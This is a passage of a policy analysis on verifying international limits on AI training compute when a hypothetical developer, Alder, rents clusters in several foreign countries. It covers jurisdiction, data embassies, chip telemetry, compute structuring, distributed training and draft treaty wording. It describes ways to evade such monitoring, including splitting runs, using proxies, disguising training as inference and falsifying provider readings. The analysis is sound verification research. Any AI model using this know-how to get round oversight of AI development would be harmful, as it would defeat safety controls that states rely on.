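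Courts don't always accept such laws as an excuse. In 2019 an American judge fined three Chinese banks $50,000 a day each for refusing to hand over records about a Hong Kong company suspected of financing North Korea. The banks argued that Chinese law required the request to go through the Chinese government. An appeals court upheld the fines, so the banks could not obey both countries' laws.

A similar conflict can arise when one government wants a company to drop a customer and another forbids it. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, ended its phone and internet contracts with Iran's Bank Melli after the United States restored sanctions. An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with some of those sanctions. The EU's highest court held in 2021 that the termination could be invalid unless keeping the customer would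 have cost the company disproportionately.

Data centers in Southeast Asia may soon be in the same position. Suppose Rowan, a Malaysian provider with a sales office in Shanghai, rents 12,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. If the US government refuses Rowan a license under the remote access rule and Rowan keeps the tenant, Rowan may never be able to buy another Nvidia chip. If Rowan ends the contract, the tenant could sue in China, where a 2021 law allows claims against companies that carry out foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures". A Chinese court would have to decide whether the license rule is such a measure. Malaysian law wouldn't require Rowan either to keep the tenant or to end the contract.

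State A can avoid much of this by asking Alder for its own copies of the records, because the host's secrecy law usually has less effect on what a foreign customer does with its own files. State A would still need the provider's records to check that Alder's were complete.

A treaty could remove the conflict if the host joined it. The French law makes an exception for treaties, and EU data protection law generally recognizes foreign orders for personal data only if an international agreement supports them. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that lift the legal barriers, so providers in one country can directly answer certain orders from the other in serious crime cases. Large training rentals would need their own agreement, but a much narrower one, because State A wouldn't have to see anybody's messages.

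### Data embassies

Some hosts go further and give up part of their authority over a site. A data embassy is a server room or data center that one country hosts for another and legally protects in much the same way as an embassy. Estonia opened the first one, in Luxembourg, under an agreement signed in 2017. It keeps backup copies of important government databases there, in case a cyberattack or an invasion destroys the originals. The rooms remain Luxembourg's territory, but its officials can't normally enter without Estonia's consent.

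Estonia's site holds land registers and similar records, not thousands of AI chips. In 2018, Bahrain adopted a law that extends part of the idea to commercial customers. Data that foreigners store in its cloud data centers can remain subject to their home country's law.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something much larger. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for a consultation that closed in May 2025. The draft was only a proposal at that stage, and an enacted version could differ. It describes three kinds of site:

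- A private hub is a data center for a foreign government's exclusive use. That government's law applies inside, and it gets immunities under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub works in a similar way, but a company runs it under an agreement with the foreign government.
- A virtual hub belongs to a cloud provider that serves ordinary customers. The customers' data is subject to the law of a designated foreign state, whose courts can issue orders about it with Saudi help.

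Suppose State A's defense ministry trained a model in a private hub near Riyadh. Saudi officials probably couldn't inspect the hub without State A's consent. If State A's pledge covered only its own territory, State A's partners couldn't demand an inspection either, because the hub is outside that territory. The pledge would have to cover sites under State A's jurisdiction or control anywhere, as nuclear inspection agreements do. Saudi Arabia would also have to let the inspectors enter the country and reach the hub.

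The problem would be worse if the guest were a government outside the treaty. Saudi Arabia could then join the treaty, allow inspections everywhere else in the kingdom, and truthfully tell its partners that it had no right to open the hub to inspectors. A treaty could prevent this by barring members from granting immunity to any large cluster unless the guest accepted the same inspections.

In a virtual hub, Saudi inspectors might still be able to count the chips and read the power meter, but only the foreign state could order the provider to hand over logs.

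### Ships and satellites

A ship on the high seas is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, so if Alder rented a cluster on board, the flag state would take the host's place. Many owners register ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, where they have no other business, and can change flags between voyages. The owner of a floating data center could do the same. A large container ship's engine can produce more than the 17 megawatts that 12,000 H100s need, although fuel would be expensive and the data link would probably be slow. When the ship came into port, the port state's officials could board it.

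The 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives the state that registers a satellite jurisdiction and control over it, in addition to the duty of supervision in Article VI. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025. At the efficiency assumed for Alder, that chip would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could not easily visit a much larger cluster in orbit, so they would have to count its chips before launch and rely on records from the ground afterward.

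| Site | Whose authority applies | Who could admit inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data center | The host state's | The host state |
| Private hub under the Saudi draft | Mainly the guest state's | The guest state, with passage through Saudi Arabia |
| Ship on the high seas | The flag state's | The flag state |
| Fixed platform within 200 nautical miles of a coast | The coastal state's | The coastal state |
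| Satellite | The state of registration's | That state before launch, nobody in practice afterward |

### A host that has joined nothing

If one of Alder's three hosts stays outside the treaty, the members can offer it a side agreement. The host would report large rentals by members' companies and admit inspectors to those clusters, and in return it might get chips, investment or lower tariffs. It wouldn't have to limit its own companies.

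The trade agreement that Malaysia and the United States signed in October 2025 shows that such a bargain can draw criticism at home. It exempted 1,711 Malaysian products from a 19% American tariff and included a clause on aligning with American restrictions against third countries. Critics called the deal an "act of surrender", according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* (2025). Yin (2025), in *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, warns that the deal's obligations, including those on export controls, could reduce Malaysia's freedom to set its own policy.

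The Malaysian government replied that the clause did not bind it to follow American sanctions. MITI said Malaysia would act under its own law and on its own timetable, after talks with Washington. That may be good politics, but a side agreement on training runs couldn't give the host so much discretion. If a host could take six months to consider each request, a 100-day run would be over before anyone arrived at the data center. A narrow agreement with firm deadlines would be easier to defend than a broad promise to align with Washington.

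Members that supply chips can instead make inspection a condition of sale. The host's government doesn't have to sign anything, because the operator accepts the condition when it buys the chips. The host can object that a foreign government is regulating businesses on its soil without its consent. It can also object that the American country license is unfair, because companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Conditions that applied equally to the supplier's own companies would be easier to accept, but they would still give the host a reason to look for Chinese chips, and State A would need a chip-making partner willing to impose them.

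The members could also forbid their companies to rent large clusters in any country that isn't on an approved list. A host country could get on the list without joining the treaty if it licensed its operators, kept records of large rentals and let inspectors in. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention has prohibited its members since 2000 from trading certain chemicals with countries outside the convention.

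A host left off the list would probably call this a boycott and point out that it had broken no promise. It might also argue that the ban discriminated against its cloud companies under world trade rules. The members would reply that those rules have a security exception. The sovereignty objection is weakest here, since State A would give orders only to Alder and nobody would have to enter the host's territory. But the ban would miss Finch, which isn't a member's company, unless State A could prove that Alder was behind the rental.

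A list's effect would also depend on who used it. Renting Alder's three clusters would cost about $170 million, less than 1% of the data center and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in nine months. So Malaysia could ignore a ban by State A alone, but it would find it hard to ignore one that also covered American cloud companies.

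## How could inspectors find compute that a state has not declared?

State A can forbid Alder to rent clusters in unapproved countries, but its partners will want to know whether Alder has obeyed. If Alder has declared a rental, they need to check that the declaration is accurate. If Alder has declared nothing, they first have to discover that the rental exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way, and also separates unexplained work at known data centers from hidden data centers. Alder's clusters are in ordinary commercial data centers, so Alder only has to hide the contracts and the work.

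Inspectors can check declared compute well and still miss compute that a state has not declared. Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on nuclear facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed others, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Other governments discovered the weapons programs involved, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. Alder needs only 100 days to train a model, so State A's partners would have much less time to discover undeclared training.

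### Checking a rental that Alder has declared

Suppose Alder declares that it is renting 12,000 H100s for 100 days. State A's partners want the provider to confirm the number of chips, the dates and the type of work, without revealing Alder's code, data or weights.

The provider already has records of the chip count and dates. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies keep such records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and act against those that break the rules.

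The type of work is harder to confirm. Alder has little reason to disguise a training run it has declared. The check matters more if Alder says it is using a cluster for inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. The pledge allows inference without notice, so Alder could hide a training run by calling it inference.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether basic readings from chips can reveal hidden training. They recorded nine readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They used these readings to build a program that recognizes training, and it was right 98.2% of the time. On the hardest disguised jobs, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The program doesn't see the customer's code, data or weights,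 so a provider could use it without exposing them.

The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. If it worked as well in practice, false alarms would be manageable. In a country with 500 large rentals, 20 of them for training, it would flag the 20 and about 15 others, and inspectors could ask all 35 customers for an explanation.

The method depends on who is hiding the run. A customer like Alder controls its own software but not the provider's machines, so it can't easily alter the readings. A provider helping Alder could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-proof hardware would prevent this, but they didn't build it.

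An inspector could instead measure the electricity going into the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a probe on the power supply of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their program distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. Training was especially easy to recognize while the chip was updating the model's weights.

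A third experiment comes closer to checking a declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares two kinds of detector that use the current a chip draws. One learns from labeled examples of training. The other learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything different, so an inspector wouldn't need examples of every possible violation but would need a reliable recording of the declared work for comparison.

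These experiments are small. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight data-center chips at once, while each of Alder's clusters has 12,000. A larger cluster may be easier to classify because its chips work together, but the experiments don't show that accuracy would be the same at that scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers change how they build models.

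### Records that the provider can't alter

State A's partners may not trust the provider, particularly if the host's government owns it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses having chips sign summaries of their own activity. Modern AI chips already contain unique cryptographic keys that prove their identity. With a similar key, a chip could sign a daily record of how long it ran and how heavily it was used. Anyone could then check that the provider had not changed the record.

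This is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around most chip-based methods until researchers solve several technical problems. Owners might also have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

Baker and colleagues also describe a way to check a declared run with equipment outside the chips. Alder would save copies of the model and its data during training. Inspectors would choose a few short stretches of the run and repeat them on a separate, secure cluster. If they got the same results, Alder probably did the training it declared. Inspectors would then use power meters at the original site to check whether that training accounted for all of the chips' activity.

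Alder would worry that its model could be stolen, because the inspectors' cluster would have to process it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests building a data center that both sides have verified and that can run such checks privately. The paper estimates that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include making special-purpose hardware and installing it in the data centers.

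### What a chip's location reveals

Inspectors can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A trusted computer sends the chip a challenge that requires that chip's key to complete. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Johor could respond to a computer in Singapore almost immediately, while one in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

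*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors can estimate a chip's location more closely by using several trusted computers. Internet cables rarely follow a straight line, so the estimate is still approximate. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it on another machine.

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers could add location checks through a firmware update, using features the chips already have. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require such checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

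Location checks would help much more against smuggling than against an undeclared rental. The chips Alder rents are where their owner says they are, and their location doesn't show who is logging in. The checks could still show that a provider has 12,000 chips at a site and isn't counting the same chips at two sites.

### Adding up three contracts

Even if all three providers report honestly, someone still has to combine their figures. At 40% utilization, an H100 does 40% of the 990 trillion operations per second it could theoretically do. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each of Alder's clusters delivers:

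990 × 10^12 × 12,000 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The three clusters together deliver about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the ceiling, but only a body that sees all three contracts can find the breach.

That body would also need to know how efficiently Alder used the chips. At 30% utilization, the three clusters would deliver 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Alder would be within the ceiling. If Alder trained in a shorter number format, the same chips could do twice as many operations per second, and the total could be well over 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Without measurements from the clusters, the body would need an agreed utilization rate and number format.

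Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose counting compute by having providers record each large customer's chips, rental period and network traffic, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. "Structuring" is a banking term for splitting a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule. Providers could identify customers by number instead of name.

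For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest reporting individual jobs from 10^24. The lower threshold is necessary because several smaller jobs can add up to one large run. One of Alder's clusters would pass this threshold in less than three days. To keep every 100-day rental below it, Alder would have to rent fewer than 300 chips each time, and it would need more than a hundred such rentals to exceed the legal limit.

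The central body would look at all of a customer's jobs that might be training. It would add up jobs that ran one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total compute or speed was high enough, an inspector would investigate. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't defeat this method, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

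Nobody has tested the system, and two of its assumptions are doubtful for foreign compute. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, but Tencent and ByteDance have already reserved frontier-size clusters through a Japanese provider and a Malaysian one, and a lower ceiling would bring in many more providers. It also assumes that the body knows which jobs belong to the same customer. If Alder rented one cluster itself and the other two through Finch, the body would see two customers, each below the ceiling, unless it knew that Finch was acting for Alder.

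### One run or three?

Finding 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP under Alder's name doesn't prove a violation. Alder may have trained three separate models with 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP each, which State A's pledge allows without notice. The body needs to know whether work on one cluster contributed to a model trained on another.

If Alder used the clusters one after another, the later ones must have started with a partly trained model. The provider might notice a large transfer as the job began. The training log would be better evidence, because a partly trained model predicts much better from the first step than a new one, which starts with random weights. Good early predictions aren't proof, since Alder could have started with a model that another company had published.

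If the clusters worked at the same time, they would normally exchange updates at regular intervals. Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to be noticeable even if Alder greatly reduced it. They admit that their method could fail if developers learned to train large parts of a model almost independently and combine them afterward.

Alder can settle the question more easily than the inspectors can, by showing them three finished models, each with its training log and copies saved throughout training. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of each run, as they would when checking a declared rental. If Alder could produce only one model, it would have to explain what the other two clusters had been doing.

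### How well does training work across distant sites?

Alder's plan is practical only if a developer can train one model in several places. Using the clusters one after another loses almost no efficiency, but it takes 300 days instead of 100. Using them at the same time is faster, but the sites have to exchange information over long distances.

Large companies can already train a single model across several data centers linked by fast private connections. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips in two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Lockwood notes in *Multicluster training* that Google trained its Gemini model across several sites.

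Companies also have a commercial reason to spread their compute across sites. A single site may not have enough power and cooling for more than 100,000 chips, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers, but expects developers to build larger individual data centers first. As more companies connect their sites for legitimate reasons, heavy traffic between two clusters will become weaker evidence of a hidden training run.

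Other methods need much less communication. Chips normally exchange results after every training step, but with a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps (up to 500 in the original experiments) before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version from Google that lets the other sites continue if one is slow or fails. Models trained this way performed about as well as normally trained ones. The paper's results for up to 2.4 million chips come from simulated failures, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

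*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit network. Many data centers already have connections this fast, so bandwidth alone wouldn't stop Alder from training a model across several sites.

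Volunteers and small companies have gone further and trained models over the ordinary internet. The table gives estimates of the compute used in three of these runs, based on the standard approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Run | Model | Training compute | Reported result | Increase needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Similar to a centrally trained model with similar compute | 1,700 times |
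| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% of the efficiency of centralized H100s | 3,900 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Competitive with some centrally trained models | 210 times |

Pluralis-8B provides the clearest measure of how much extra computing capacity is needed to train outside a data center. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 computers, mostly with consumer chips, contributed to the run over 40 days. At 63% efficiency, they needed about 1.6 times as much computing capacity as a data center to process the same amount of text. By the table's estimates, the run in *Covenant-72B* (2026) used much more compute, but still only half a percent of State A's ceiling.

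Training becomes less efficient as developers split it across more sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight with DiLoCo hurts a model about as much as cutting its training compute by a third. With 10,000 sites, developers might need six times as much compute for the same result. Alder has only three sites, so its penalty should be fairly small. Even with the eight-site penalty, its split run would produce a model about as good as a single-site run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

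Volunteer networks may also exceed a pledged ceiling before they catch up with frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet runs have grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that these networks will gather enough chips to do so this decade. But State A's ceiling doesn't rise with the frontier. If internet runs kept growing twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, the largest would exceed 10^26 FLOP in less than two years, and would exceed a lower ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in about one year.

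### Finding a rental that nobody declared

If Alder and its providers report nothing, inspectors have to look for mismatches between records that different people keep for their own reasons. A rental missing from the declarations may still appear in a chip maker's sales, a bank's payments or a site's electricity bill.

| Record | Usually kept by | What a mismatch might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
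| Chip sales | Chip makers, server makers and customs | A provider owns more chips than it reported | Smuggling and resale |
| Data center register | The host state | An unregistered or unexpectedly large site | Usually doesn't name tenants |
| Provider's accounts | The cloud company | Busy chips with no declared customer | The provider may be helping to hide the run |
| Payments | Banks and tax authorities | Alder paid for more compute than it declared | A proxy may make the payment |
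| Power use | Grid operators | Chips that are supposedly idle are running | Doesn't show whose work it is |
| Released models | The public | A model seems too capable for the declared compute | The developer may keep the model secret |

Suppose a provider in one of Alder's host countries has bought 40,000 H100s. Its reported customers use 28,000, and it says the rest are waiting for tenants. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 28,000 chips would draw about 39 megawatts, but the site has been drawing 56 for weeks. All 40,000 chips would draw about that much, so somebody is probably using the other 12,000. The provider's accounts show $58 million from Finch, and Finch's bank received a similar sum from Alder. Each record could have an innocent explanation, but together they give inspectors a good reason to demand the contract.

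This works much better for a single site than for a whole country. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips in China is more than a million H100-equivalents, so nobody could find 12,000 missing chips in the national total. At a site with 40,000 chips, those 12,000 would be 30% of the total.

Chip tracking is a good place to start because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors would struggle to find secret data centers and recommends tracking the chips instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an audited chip registry, backed by location checks. But a registry of owners would list Alder's clusters under three cloud companies. To be useful for State A's pledge, it would also have to record who rents the chips.

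The payment records would then connect the customer to the cluster. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes adapting anti-money-laundering (AML) methods to track important points in the AI supply chain, with the aim of detecting both large training runs and preparations for them. If Alder hid behind a proxy, State A would also need the cooperation of Finch's bank.

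Satellite images can give inspectors an independent check on buildings and construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centers in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, with company announcements and official records. It found inconsistencies and concluded that announcements and permits were not reliable enough on their own.

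Outside analysts can also estimate a site's capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. But these estimates can't show who has rented part of a building, and Alder's clusters would look the same from above whether or not Alder had declared them.

A released model provides another clue. If Alder published a model with a trillion parameters and said it had trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, the training would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the model used all its parameters for every token. If Alder's only declared cluster could have supplied just a third of that, State A should ask where the rest came from.

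Without those details, inspectors would have to judge from the model's performance, which is much less reliable. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. Alder could therefore use 4 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it declared, to train a model as good as one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP the year before. Inspectors should request records when a model is surprisingly good, but its performance alone isn't evidence of an undeclared run.

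### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A whistleblower who knows about the run could save inspectors much of this work. Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programs relatively quickly, because the programs need no new technology. They are less sure how well such programs would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that someone who secretly trained a model across tens of thousands of small sites would need many technicians to set up and maintain them, and that at least one would probably talk. (MIRI is the research institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.) But Alder needs only three ordinary cloud providers, whose technicians replace broken chips for many customers and would see nothing unusual about Alder's. Perhaps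 a few dozen people know that all three clusters are training the same model, and most of them are Alder's own engineers and managers.

State A can protect and reward an engineer who reports the run if it wants to enforce its pledge, but the engineer may face prison if State A is behind the run. The treaty would then need a way for the engineer to contact the partners directly, and the partners might have to offer the engineer's family somewhere safe to live. An engineer at one of the foreign providers would be safer but know less.

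Inspectors could also interview Alder's staff separately and compare their accounts of when a model started training, which cluster it used and why the run stopped. People who had worked on three different models should describe three different histories. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews are less useful if the staff can lie convincingly.

Intelligence agencies might intercept messages between Alder and its providers, or recruit someone inside the company. They don't need State A's permission, but few treaty members have agencies that could do this. An agency may refuse to show its evidence to protect its source, and the other members would then have to decide whether to believe the agency. It could instead quietly suggest to the treaty's inspectors which provider to ask for records, and the inspectors might then find evidence they could show to everyone.

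*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends combining whistleblowing with chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on unregistered clusters. This combination also seems sensible for rented compute, because an engineer's report is much more convincing if it matches a payment and a power bill.

### Verification plans that depend on access to the chips

Much of the verification literature is about what a state could let others inspect in its own data centers. State A can offer inspectors access to a cluster at home, but it has no right to put a sensor in a data center in Malaysia. This limit affects some proposals more than others.

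Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use the chips themselves, devices that read the traffic between chips, or sensors such as power meters, so they need the cooperation of whoever controls the data center. The other three use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which work better for Alder because they focus on people who may still be in State A. The plan in *Verification for International AI Governance* also needs special hardware inside data centers, so State A would have to persuade each host or provider to install it.

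The approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is easier to apply abroad because it tracks chips instead of starting with a state's list of data centers. The same registry can include a chip in Malaysia and one in State A, but linking the Malaysian chip to Alder would still require information from the provider.

MIRI's more recent plan relies on a treaty with broad membership. MIRI expects members to find and track a very large share of the world's AI chips at the start, which would leave few for a secret network. MIRI also added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to its definition of a cluster that needs monitoring. Its simulations suggest that this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on small sites. However, State A and a few partners couldn't register most of the world's chips,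 and the memory limit wouldn't apply in a host country that hadn't adopted it.

Work on cloud providers deals with rented compute more directly. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), split runs are hard to spot unless providers share information, a problem Seferis and Fist try to solve. Rahman and Tajdari explain that spotting these runs also depends on each provider recognizing training on its own machines. Their experiments suggest that providers could do this fairly well when customers make little effort to hide it.

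Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on what providers report and who receives it. A smaller arrangement might be enough for State A. If the three countries where Alder rents required providers to report large rentals to the same body, that body could add up Alder's contracts without any new chips or sensors. But Alder could move its next rental to a fourth country, and the body would not learn of it unless that country or its provider had also joined.

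## What should a commitment say about foreign compute?

Alder can always rent its next cluster in a fourth country, so State A's pledge has to apply to Alder rather than to the data center. Existing treaty drafts and laws differ on whether they apply to the company or the data center, sometimes because of a few words.

### The wording of the draft treaties

In Scher and colleagues' draft, each member agrees not to exceed the training limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. Alder is arguably such an entity because State A can regulate it wherever it operates, and the ban would then cover all three of its clusters. But Alder could argue that "within its jurisdiction" means within State A's territory. Adding "wherever the training takes place" would settle the question.

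Other parts of the draft depend on where the chips are. Members must register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within their jurisdiction and update the register at least every 90 days. Each entry must include the location, type and number of chips, but needn't name the customer. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the inspectors couldn't enter a data center because its host hadn't joined, Alder couldn't lawfully train there. The draft is therefore quite strict about rented compute abroad, as long as "jurisdiction" includes Alder.

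Non-members could still rent chips in member states, because inspectors would monitor those chips. For data centers in non-member states, the draft relies mainly on cutting off new chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members wouldn't have to enforce the ban against non-members. They could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions or, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military action. State A's partners would need a milder response to a late notice from Alder.

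*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. If every country joined, it wouldn't matter where Alder rented compute. If some stayed out, a commitment that copied the chemical convention's rule on conduct abroad would not cover Alder itself.

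### Laws that follow the developer or the model

The EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model and presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Alder's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run is twelve times the threshold, and splitting it across three countries would make no difference. But Alder could avoid the Act by keeping the model off the EU market.

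California's SB 53 instead regulates the developer, meaning a company that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, puts the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before. The law does not expressly combine their compute, which would leave a loophole for a company like Alder that trained partly through subsidiaries.

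New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. It covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such limit. The limit could protect New York's law from a constitutional challenge over its effect on trade between US states. Alder could avoid coverage by training abroad and having no New York customers, although the law might still apply to its model if it had a team of engineers in Manhattan.

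The final RAISE Act also leaves out distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Alder could exploit a similar gap in a pledge by having Finch train a large model abroad and bringing home only a distilled copy. Training the copy might take so little compute that Alder wouldn't have to give notice of it. To close this gap, State A's pledge would have to count the large training run as Alder's.

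The White House accord of 29 September 2026 binds its signatories as companies. Its text, quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to adopt four layers of controls and audits. The quoted passages set no condition on where the training takes place. The signatories state that "[e]very company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord would therefore cover a model that Google trained in Malaysia just as it would cover one trained in Iowa.

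*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord doesn't limit training compute or require companies to report it to another country. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, which rent much of their compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

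| Text | Who or what it covers | Alder's three rented clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Member states and entities within their jurisdiction | Probably covered, but the wording is open to dispute |
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market | Covered once Alder offers the model there |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Covered by its wording, if California has authority over Alder |
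| RAISE Act | Models with a link to New York | Covered only if Alder develops, deploys or operates the model partly there |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Not covered, because Alder hasn't signed |

### Whose training runs count?

The three laws make companies answer to a regulator, whereas State A has to answer to other states. The clauses below are a draft for State A's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. The wording is new, but some of the ideas come from existing texts, which the explanations cite. The numbers are also new unless the explanation gives a source.

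> **1.** State A will not train an AI model anywhere using more than 10^26 FLOP without giving its partners 60 days' notice. It will take the measures below to hold covered persons, and anyone training a model in State A, to the same rule.

> **2.** Covered persons are State A's public bodies, companies registered or headquartered there, and citizens or residents who direct a training run. They stay covered for a year after they leave.

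State A would be in breach if its defense ministry exceeded the ceiling without notice, even if the rest of the government had been careful. It would only have to make a serious effort to prevent private companies from doing the same, and the later clauses set the minimum for that effort. Scher and colleagues similarly distinguish what a member does from what it permits. The clause covers citizens who direct a run but not everyone who works on one, because State A has no good reason to regulate each of its engineers at foreign companies.

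> **3.** A run counts as a covered person's own if that person owns at least a quarter of the company training the model, pays for more than half the computing, directs the training, or agreed beforehand to receive the weights.

> **4.** No covered person may knowingly pay for, direct or supply data to a run that needs notice if nobody has given it.

The 25% ownership threshold comes from American customer checks, and the other tests come from the idea of control by contract. Together they cover Finch's run and the laboratory that Alder and two foreign companies own in equal shares. A pension fund with a 30% stake in a foreign laboratory would have to report what it knew about a training run there, but couldn't be expected to stop it. Buying a finished model wouldn't count, because the buyer had no agreement before the training.

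Clause 4 bans assistance, as the weapons conventions do, so that State A can prosecute Alder at home for paying Finch. The word "knowingly" protects a company that sells Finch cooling equipment without knowing about the run.

### Adding up the compute

> **5.** All compute used to train one model counts toward a single total, whatever its provider, country or date. Further training of a model that someone else has published requires notice if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP.

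The first sentence requires cumulative counting, as the EU and California laws do, and adds up compute from several providers. Without the second sentence, the clause would cause trouble for ordinary users. Suppose a bank in State A downloads a model that a foreign company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and adapts it with 10^21 more. The total is three times the ceiling, though the bank added almost none of it.

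SB 53 avoids this by counting only developers that have used, or intend to use, enough compute themselves to exceed the threshold. But Alder could then start from a published model and add 9 × 10^25 FLOP without notice. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for further training, at a tenth of their main limit. At the same ratio, State A's threshold for further training would be 10^25 FLOP, which would exempt the bank and cover Alder.

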